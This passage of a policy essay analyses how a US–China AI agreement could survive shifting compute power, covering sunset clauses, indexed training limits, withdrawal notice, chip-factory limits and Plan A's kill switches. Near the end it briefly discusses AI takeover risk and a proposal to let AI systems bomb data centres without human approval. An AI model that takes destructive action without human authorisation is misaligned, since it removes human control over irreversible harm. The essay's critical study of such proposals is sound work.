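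Finke compares possible conditions for lifting the limit by how well they track the real danger, how easily everyone can verify that they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it tracks the danger poorly. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best but is harder to verify. He also considers lifting the limit if AI causes few serious incidents, but warns that anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

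Finke points out other weaknesses of a fixed date. If developers are confident that the parties won't renew, they can spend the last years preparing to expand, so the agreement might have to restrict preparations too. The date also gives lobbyists a target. Under his own proposal, the agreement ends unless the parties agree on something, so a state that expects to win a race in the fifth year can end it by refusing every proposal. Five years from the end of 2026 would be the end of 2031, when the United States might still have ten times as much compute as China.

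Finke's limit also moves in the wrong direction for a declining margin, because he envisages raising it in steps as AI becomes safer. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, even an unchanged limit would by then allow a run equivalent to one 243 times the limit at signing. He accepts that capabilities would keep improving under a constant limit, but he doesn't propose lowering it.

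Sunset clauses cause a different problem, because the limits depend on one another. Suppose that in the worked example with 100,000 and 50,000 chips, the cap on chips ended after one year and the limit on training runs stayed. If state A doubled its chip stock by the end of the second year, it could finish the forbidden run in 16 days instead of 32. The training limit would still be in force, but B would have less time to notice a violation. The Iran deal had the same weakness, because its centrifuge limit ended five years before its uranium limit.

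### What a review does for a declining party

If one party expects to grow weaker, a review may only set the date on which it loses. In the earlier example, party A's chance of winning a conflict falls from 0.7 to 0.6 in a year, so fighting now is worth 6 years' prizes to it, while peace is worth at most 5.5.

If the parties review the terms every three months instead of once a year, A's total loss is the same but is split into four parts. A's chance falls by 2.5 points between reviews. A fall of about 1.1 points is now enough for conflict, compared with 4.4 under annual reviews, because B can give A only a quarter of a year's prize before the next review. Even if A received the whole prize in all four quarters, peace would still be worth about 5.5.

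If A's strength fell more slowly, by 2.5 points a year over four years, B could compensate A along the way, although Krainin's result shows that even a slow decline can lead to conflict if it lasts. A review schedule changes only the timing of the parties' discussions, not the speed of the decline.

The parties could instead agree to limit how fast the terms may move. Suppose A starts with 0.7 of the prize, and its share may fall by at most one percentage point a year until it reaches 0.5. If B kept to this limit, peace would be worth about 6.2 to A, and A would sign. With a limit of two points a year, peace would be worth 5.8, and A would prefer conflict. But a year after signing, the remaining terms are worth 6.1 to A, and fighting is worth only 5. B could then ignore the limit and offer 0.5 a year, and A would have no better alternative. If A expects this, peace is worth only 5.2 at the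 start, and A would not sign.

So the bound works only if B would lose more by breaking it than the 1.1 years' prize it would gain. Other states could impose such a loss, perhaps by restricting trade, but they would have to confront a state that was becoming more powerful.

Tingley, who studies the same commitment problem, finds that war becomes more likely as the parties become more likely to keep dealing with each other. A party that expects to grow weaker has more reason to fight now if it cares more about the future or is surer that it will have to negotiate later from a weaker position. A scheduled review makes that later negotiation more certain.

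Reviews work much better when nobody knows who will gain. Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.6. A then loses nothing on average by waiting, and peace is worth up to 6.4 to it. After the change, the party that gained would want to leave an agreement with fixed terms, but a review lets it ask for more instead. This reconciles Koremenos with the bargaining model, because an end date protects states against surprises but doesn't help a state that already knows it will be weaker.

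Forecasts of compute until about 2029 are mostly unfavourable to China, so Beijing would expect to lose at an early review. Forecasts for the 2030s are much less certain, so both governments might accept a review then. But B's margin in the worked example disappears after 17 months, so an agreement first reviewed in the 2030s could have stopped protecting B years earlier.

### Who may change the limits

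The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. Staff at a technical body can test models trained within the limits to learn how capable a model a training run of a given size can now produce. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director can immediately change the limits on training runs and chip clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approves them. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. It would hold a review conference every three years and invite all parties, though Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter.

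An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, gave the council 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties would elect. If the members couldn't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes could outvote both the United States and China. Neither would be likely to accept that, so the later draft's veto is more realistic.

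The veto protects a declining party from a rival that wants looser limits, but it also blocks tighter ones. Since a constant limit allows more capable models every year, a state that benefits from this can reject every reduction. After an emergency cut, it would have to wait only 30 days. The drafters could instead make the limit fall automatically, by two-thirds a year for example, unless both governments agreed to slow it down, so that a veto would keep the limit tight.

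Plan A has far less procedure. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan explains in detail how each government could cripple the other's data centres but not how they would settle a dispute before doing so. In the plan's scenario, such a dispute arises in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while it works. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American ones want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. In general, countries ban whatever a majority of them considers unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

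The critic replies that agreements are supposed to replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure does. Governments would hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to a rival without knowing how it would handle disagreements. The critic also suspects that the procedure is missing because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. One of the scenario's authors answered that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred a loose one. They would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one, and they think openness about research, combined with mutual vulnerability, is already a significant improvement on the present.

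The loose version particularly disadvantages a declining party, because if bargaining power decides every dispute, the terms change as soon as power does. Written rules would at least delay the change, although a much stronger state might ignore them.

Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as power shifts. He would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and add withdrawal periods, third parties to settle disputes, and concessions that a state can reverse. Reversibility matters a good deal for AI. For example, the United States could cut off China's access to rented chips but couldn't take back chips it had sold, so China would prefer to buy them.

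### An indexed training limit

An indexed cap would spare the parties a new negotiation every time algorithms improved. They would choose a set of tests and a passing score, and measure how many operations a developer needed at signing to train a model that reached it. Each year they would measure again and set:

new limit = original limit × operations needed now ÷ operations needed at signing

If the limit started at 10^24 operations and were lowered to match a threefold improvement each year, it would be about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. After a little more than four years it would reach 10^22, the level below which the draft treaty requires no reports. The drafters would therefore have to index that reporting level too, and inspectors would have to monitor many more ordinary runs.

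The technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be the natural choice to measure algorithmic progress, because it would see the code and data of every run above 10^22 operations. Its picture would still be incomplete, because the draft bans most research on better algorithms. Law-abiding developers would report little progress, and anyone who had made a large improvement illegally would hide it. The index would therefore be more accurate for widely known improvements than for secret ones.

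The parties would also want different results. A state with better secret algorithms gets more out of each permitted operation, so it would prefer a high limit and could run its declared projects inefficiently to make progress look slow. A state with worse algorithms would want the limit to fall quickly. Either could also dispute the tests, because developers can train a model specifically to pass them, which makes algorithms look better than they are, and a test in English may give a different result from one in Chinese. Even honest experts could disagree widely. Based on the range that Ho and colleagues estimated for past progress, the limit after two years could be anywhere from about 3.6 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 operations, more than an eightfold difference.

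Basing the index on the most efficient run anyone had demonstrated would reduce the incentive to hide progress. A state couldn't keep the limit high by submitting bad results, because its rival could lower the limit by demonstrating a more efficient run. But the rival would have to reveal its method to inspectors, and perhaps indirectly to covert projects.

An indexed limit would keep legal models from becoming more capable, but it wouldn't preserve the breakout margin. A party that cheats ignores the limit and uses the chips it has, so the time A needs for a forbidden run in the worked example would still fall from 289 days to 32 in two years. To keep it at 289 days, the parties would have to index the number of chips, and A would have to cut its stock from 100,000 to about 11,000. Few governments would destroy or hand over that much working equipment because a formula required it.

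### Escalator clauses

Britain, France and the United States included an escalator clause in the naval treaty they signed in 1936, after Japan had walked out of the talks. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan did not accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and in 1938 the three countries also raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The clause kept the treaty in force, but by then the treaty no longer restrained much.

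For AI, the trigger could be the number of chips held by a state outside the agreement. Suppose A and B may each add one chip for every chip that state C holds above 25,000. With the growth assumed earlier, C passes 25,000 chips after about 13 months and holds about 53,000 after two years. A and B would each be allowed to add about 28,000 chips by then.

| After two years | B's margin if A cheats | A's margin if B cheats |
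|---|---|---|
| No escalation | −28 days | 4 days |
| Both add 28,000 chips | −35 days | −19 days |

The clause helps both keep up with C but makes each more vulnerable to the other. A and B would also dispute the size of the allowance. Equal additions reduce A's advantage over B from 2:1 to about 1.6:1, so A would prefer that both stocks grow by the same percentage, while B would prefer equal additions.

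Without a right to inspect C, the parties would depend on intelligence to know when C had passed the trigger, and they might disagree about the evidence. A could also encourage its own companies to build data centres in C, which would bring C closer to the trigger and let A expand at home too. If C were an ally of A, B would have to ask whether the allowance compensated for C's growth or gave A a second way to grow.

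### Leaving with notice

Many arms control treaties let a party leave if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The party judges this for itself, so in practice the notice period is the main restraint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six, and the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons requires 12. The 2017 treaty also forbids a party to leave while it is involved in an armed conflict.

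Finke's four-month notice period is meant to let the signatories stay ahead of a rising outsider. It matches the fastest completed construction time for a frontier data centre, while the fastest planned time for a gigawatt site is 12 months. Four months is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements he compares it with. The period would need to change if construction became faster. Finke assumes that the signatories cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in compute.

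The calculation is less reassuring if a signatory leaves. In the worked example, A's breakout time falls below four months a little more than a year after signing, so A could then give notice, start the forbidden run the same day and finish before the notice expired. Under the 12-month notice period in the draft by Scher and colleagues, A could do this as soon as it signed, because its breakout time is then 319 days. A notice period protects the other parties only if inspections continue throughout it and those parties may respond to a violation before it ends.

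Notice also does little to help the weaker party if both states race openly. If A gave four months' notice after two years and both states then started their runs on the same day, A would finish in 32 days and B in 64. Both would have had time to prepare. A state that expects to win by surprise won't give notice, so a long notice period can make cheating more attractive than leaving openly.

Scher and colleagues try to remove the advantage a state could gain by leaving. Under their draft, a departing state must move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment out of its territory, or permanently disable them, under the supervision of the other members. If the state later works towards superintelligence, the remaining members may still attack its project. The draft also mentions stronger measures that it doesn't adopt, such as switches that would let each government permanently shut off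 the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

These terms would reduce the value of leaving, as solving the commitment problem requires. But a great power might refuse to hand over its chips when it left, and the other members would have to decide whether to use force against a nuclear state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The terms would also make the first negotiation harder because, as Fearon argues, a state would bargain fiercely over an agreement it could never easily leave.

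A state can also use a notice period as leverage, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect, after which the United States negotiated with it. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day of it remained. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. An AI agreement could require any suspended notice to start again from the beginning, but it would be harder to stop a state from threatening to leave whenever a review was due.

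### Changed circumstances

If an agreement has no exit clause, a party that wants to leave has to rely on general treaty law, most of which the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies. Article 54 lets a state leave as the treaty provides or with the consent of all parties. Article 56 bars withdrawal from a treaty with no exit terms unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 adds a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, which applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential reason for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

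An outsider's rise might qualify if the parties had not foreseen it, but gradual shifts between the signatories are much less likely to. Governments can already read forecasts of chip production and algorithmic progress, so they could hardly claim that such shifts were unforeseen. A shift in the margin also leaves the obligation unchanged. A state that promised not to train models above 10^24 operations is still bound by that limit, even if the agreement now protects it less.

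The International Court of Justice has applied Article 62 strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to use the article to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube. Hungary cited the end of communism, the project's poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The court did not consider the new knowledge completely unforeseen, and noted that the treaty had articles that let the parties adapt to it. A party trying to leave an AI agreement with a review clause would face the same objection, since the parties would have shown that they expected to revise it.

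A government could still invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties as an excuse to withdraw. The United States has never ratified the convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Unless the agreement named a tribunal, each side would decide for itself whether circumstances had changed enough to justify withdrawal.

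## Limiting or reversing the shift itself

Treaty clauses can set when the parties renegotiate and how one of them may leave, but they don't stop one party from growing faster than another. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why a rising party doesn't give up some of its future strength in advance if that strength might frighten its rival into a conflict that both would rather avoid.

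### Trading away future power

In Chadefaux's model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods. If they can bargain only over the territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war, as in Powell's work. If they can also bargain over military resources, war never happens, however large or fast the shift would have been. Each side's share of these resources determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. The rising state doesn't need to promise to be generous later, because it has given up the strength it would need to demand more.

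In the earlier bargaining example, party A's chance of winning a conflict was about to fall from 0.7 to 0.6, and A preferred to fight at once. Suppose each party's chance equals its share of the chips, and that A has 70 chips while B has 30 and plans to grow to 47. If B stopped at 36, A's chance would fall only to 0.66, and B could keep the peace by giving A nearly all of the first year's prize. B would end up with four years' worth of prizes instead of the two it would get from fighting. If B could hand over only 80% of the first year's prize, it would have to stop at 33 chips to keep the peace.

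Some of Chadefaux's historical examples are more convincing than others. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul limited the French navy to two-thirds of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack, but the two countries were at war again by 1778. On 30 July 1914, France ordered its troops back ten kilometres from the German border, which didn't prevent war. The best example may be the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. German industry could still grow, but a secret military build-up would have been hard to hide. Chadefaux adds that such bargains are more common than they look, because states often avoid a build-up they expect to cause trouble.

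The model's peaceful result depends on conditions that AI may not meet. States must be able to trade the sources of their strength, and a government can give up chips but not knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge mostly multiplies material strength. If B's algorithms became three times as efficient, B could offset the gain by giving up two-thirds of its chips. But A would have to know how efficient B's algorithms were.

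The power being conceded must also be divisible into small enough amounts. A country's first nuclear weapon changes its position all at once, and an AI system that gave its owner a decisive advantage would do the same. A would still want to fight if B conceded too little, but if B conceded too much, it would instead have reason to fear the future.

Finally, chips produce income as well as power, so giving up power means giving up income. Chadefaux finds that war is possible in this case if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one and refuses to make a large sacrifice now. He suggests that the most dangerous pair is a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, though he is cautious because nobody can observe a government's patience. By the compute estimates, China and the United States fit this description until about 2030. He also argues that third parties and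 domestic politics can make such bargains require too great a sacrifice.

### Visible factories and hidden research

Chadefaux assumes that both states can see the shift coming. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, as summarised in Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, ask what happens when they can't. They think that shifts fast enough to cause a war almost always come from a decision to build new weapons, since economies grow too slowly. Weapons programmes take years to produce results, so a stronger rival that can see one can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, and the weaker state will usually not start one. War therefore requires uncertainty about whether the programme exists. Their main case is Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration believed in a nuclear programme that Saddam Hussein didn't have.

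The political scientist David Lake objected that there was no uncertainty, because nearly everyone in the administration was convinced. But officials could be so confidently wrong only because Iraq's real position was hard to observe, which seems close to what Debs and Monteiro mean by uncertainty.

Chip factories fit their argument fairly well. Analysts can count lithography machines, and a new plant takes years to reach full output. The threat is the weak point, because bombing a Chinese factory would mean attacking a nuclear power. The United States would need a milder response that China believed it would carry out, such as cutting off spare parts or ending the agreement. A factory's purpose can also be unclear even when the factory is visible, as with the Chinese phone-memory plants.

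Hidden research fits much worse. A can't deter a project it can't see, and B can't prove that it has no such project. In the earlier example, A preferred conflict if it thought its chance of losing ground was above 44%. Suppose A initially puts the chance of a secret project at 20%, then finds evidence that is four times as likely if the project exists. A's estimate rises to 50%, so it abandons the deal, even though there is a 50% chance that no project exists.

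### Limiting growth at the source

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts its strictest trade rules on chipmaking equipment. According to the notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from one another, but not chipmaking equipment. Non-members could buy neither. The notes suggest monitoring memory, logic dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as key inputs such as EUV machines. They describe this as feasible because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips.

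Suppose a country joins the treaty and withdraws after three years, as MIRI fears. During those years it gains 80,000 H100-equivalents a year, about what one of ASML's immersion machines could support, and 9% of its chips fail each year. It has about 219,000 when it leaves, whether it bought the chips or made them. If other members then stop all sales, three years later it has 165,000 chips if it relied on buying them and 384,000 if it makes its own.

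The equipment rule therefore matters most in a long race. Starting on the day of withdrawal, either country could complete the 10^27-operation run from the worked example in about 132 days at 40% utilisation, long before its factories made any difference. Stopping a quick breakout would still require limits on chips already in data centres.

A limit on factories would considerably slow the shift between China and the United States. The American stock grew by about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and the Chinese stock by about 1.2 million, according to the earlier estimates. If both countries kept adding chips at those rates, the American lead would rise from 11 to one at the end of 2026 to about 13 to one at the end of 2028, instead of 24 to one. In the 2030s, the limit would hold back the Chinese expansion that American planners fear.

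This makes a factory limit more promising than a freeze on chips alone, but the numbers are a less clear guide to which country it would favour than they seem. China made much of its 2026 output with foreign memory that it may be unable to replace. Better designs would also let Nvidia get more computation from each wafer, so the American lead could still grow under a limit on wafers.

If the agreement failed, existing factories would keep running and both countries could start expanding. The United States would be in a stronger position because its companies could order from ASML, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers, while China would depend on whatever equipment industry it had kept going during the agreement. Beijing would probably insist on continuing its research on lithography machines, which would weaken the limit.

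### Sharing out new compute

The parties could agree on how to divide production instead of slowing it. Astral Codex Ten explains why with an example from Plan A's world of very fast growth. If the American economy grew 150% a year and China's grew 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Plan A has countries limit their growth to one doubling a year through tradable compute permits, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

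When stocks grow fast, new chips soon outnumber old ones, so the chosen shares quickly determine the balance. The table starts with the estimated stocks at the end of 2026 (35 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 3.2 million in China) and assumes that their combined stock doubles every year.

| China's share of the two countries' new compute | American lead after one year | After two years | After three years |
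|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, its share of the present stock | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 20% | 6.0 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 36%, its share in Plan A by 2040 | 3.5 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

If the agreement failed, each country would keep its chips, so its negotiated share would become its starting position in the race. If its rival's share were 8%, the United States would be as far ahead as when it signed. If that share were 50%, the United States would have lost nearly all its lead within three years.

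Fixed shares prevent a shift between the parties but don't protect their margins. If states A and B in the worked example both doubled their stocks every year, A would keep its two-to-one lead, but the time it needs for a forbidden run would fall from 289 days to 72 in two years, even without better algorithms. Gan's pause runs out of time for the same reason.

Tradable permits could also provide the kind of concession Chadefaux has in mind. If the United States gave China some of its permits, China could use the compute to earn money and strengthen its position. The earlier objection to selling China chips in return for a cap was that the chips would help China break the cap. Here that is partly an advantage, because the United States couldn't easily withdraw the concession after growing stronger. The difficulty is choosing an amount that reassures China without giving it a decisive advantage.

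### Kill switches and foreign data centres

Plan A lets compute grow but tries to make the growth reversible. American and Chinese chips would keep working only while the other country sent them encrypted "continue" messages. Either side could also destroy the other's new data centres in Mongolia and Canada without attacking its home territory. Forethought calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed, the aim would be to return roughly to the position before it.

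Forethought gives the shares of compute that Plan A expects in 2040. Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, in proportions that match the pre-deal balance. The table assumes that these stores are as large as the original stocks and that the world's total compute has grown 10,000-fold since 2030, in line with Forethought's reading of the scenario.

| What happens when the deal fails in 2040 | American compute relative to Chinese compute |
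|---|---|
| Neither country loses its data centres | 1.75 to 1 |
| Both lose the data centres built under the deal | 10 to 1 |
| Only the United States loses them | 1 to 2,500 |
| Only China loses them | 44,000 to 1 |

The reversal works only if both countries lose their data centres. A country that secretly disabled the switch in its own chips could destroy its rival's compute and keep its own, so each would have a very strong incentive to try. Each would also have to inspect the other's chips constantly to check that the switch still worked.

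Even a working switch may not make the threat to destroy the data centres credible. Suppose each government cares only about its share of control over AI, which follows its share of compute, and only if the race ends safely. After an American violation, China would have 36% of the two countries' compute if it raced with the data centres intact, but 9% if both countries lost them. China would choose destruction only if it expected a safe outcome to become at least four times as likely. After a Chinese violation, the United States would have 64% if it raced with the data centres intact and 91% after destruction. The threat is therefore more credible against China than against the United States, though both governments would have to weigh the economic damage.

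That damage would be huge, because in Plan A AI systems do most of the work by 2036–37 and only 8% of Americans have jobs. Forethought argues that the parties would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since a violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. It doubts that a president would order this, given that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to loosen export controls.

### Forethought's criticism of Plan A

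Forethought's main worry about the growing stock of chips is that it would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, if a deal collapsed. Using AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes this process about five times as fast, Forethought calculates that the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the deal if the collapse came in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it came in 2040. After a collapse in 2040, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year might take less than a day, so a delay of a few days in detecting a violation or destroying the data centres could be too long to stop it.

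These speeds are probably too high. A commenter on Forethought's post pointed out that researchers have to wait for some experiments to finish, however many chips they have. Kokotajlo also described a smaller build-up, of perhaps ten or 100 times as much compute. That would imply a speed-up of five to 25 times, which would still leave much less time to respond.

Forethought also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. Chinese companies would catch up in algorithms and nearly catch up in compute. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be in a much better position to win a race than it is today. If both sides destroyed them, China would return to its old disadvantage in chips but keep its new knowledge of algorithms and chipmaking. Forethought thinks China's industrial strength could then make it dominant, with a risk of a single global dictatorship.

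It doesn't consider this objection decisive, because it expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. The objection is strongest if the deal fails late, after China has nearly caught up. If it fails in the first few years, China will have gained much less.

Forethought suggests pausing the growth of hardware and letting AI improve slowly through software. If the deal failed, there would be fewer chips to race with. Governments could also add chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had. The drawbacks are that covert projects could copy better software, and that researchers may find smaller, more efficient models harder to supervise than large ones that reason in readable text. Forethought leans towards starting with software but is unsure which approach is safer. Its argument about reversibility is good,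 and reversibility is what matters if a declining party expects the deal to collapse. But ageing chips would do little to offset the software gains.

Forethought also proposes letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. A critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's plan notes that experts might disagree for days about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. The critic also fears that a country less dependent on AI could trigger the destruction to gain an advantage, or that an unstable leader could trigger it for no good reason.

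*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls the criticisms by Tom Davidson, who raised the dry-tinder worry, constructive. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says Plan A answers him in its supplementary material and through the threat of mutual destruction. Forethought doubts that threat, so the threat can't settle the disagreement by itself. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that a badly managed pause could leave the world with more compute and a more dangerous race, though it still says a simple slowdown would probably be better than none.

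### The costs of openness and a fixed ranking

All three approaches require governments to let a rival see more of what they are doing, but Coe and Vaynman point out that inspections can expose military secrets. They argue that an agreement is possible only if inspectors can learn enough to detect cheating without learning enough to help their own side attack.

Dividing new compute would be the least intrusive option, since inspectors could mostly count deliveries, though they would still have to look for hidden chips. Limiting equipment would require them to inspect factories that may also make military chips. Kill switches would require the most openness, because a government relying on them would have to know where its rival's data centres were and how to disable their chips. It would need the same information for a surprise attack.

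As a breakout margin shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring required rises by 69% in 18 months, while military secrets remain just as sensitive. An agreement could therefore satisfy Coe and Vaynman's condition at signing but not a year later. Slowing compute growth would help, because longer breakout times would let inspectors detect cheating with less intrusive methods.

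The ranking itself is harder to fix. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by letting it catch up, which Washington may find unacceptable, while an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like technological containment. One of Plan A's authors replied to another critic that a party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader. That is plausible, but it means China's interest in a deal could fade if its factories began to catch up, just as American interest increased.

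The United States and China might be able to compromise on shares of new compute. Giving China 20% would more than halve the American lead in three years, but the United States would still have over four times as much compute as China. Both governments would have to defend that split at home, Washington against the charge that it was a gift to a rival and Beijing against the charge that it had accepted second place.
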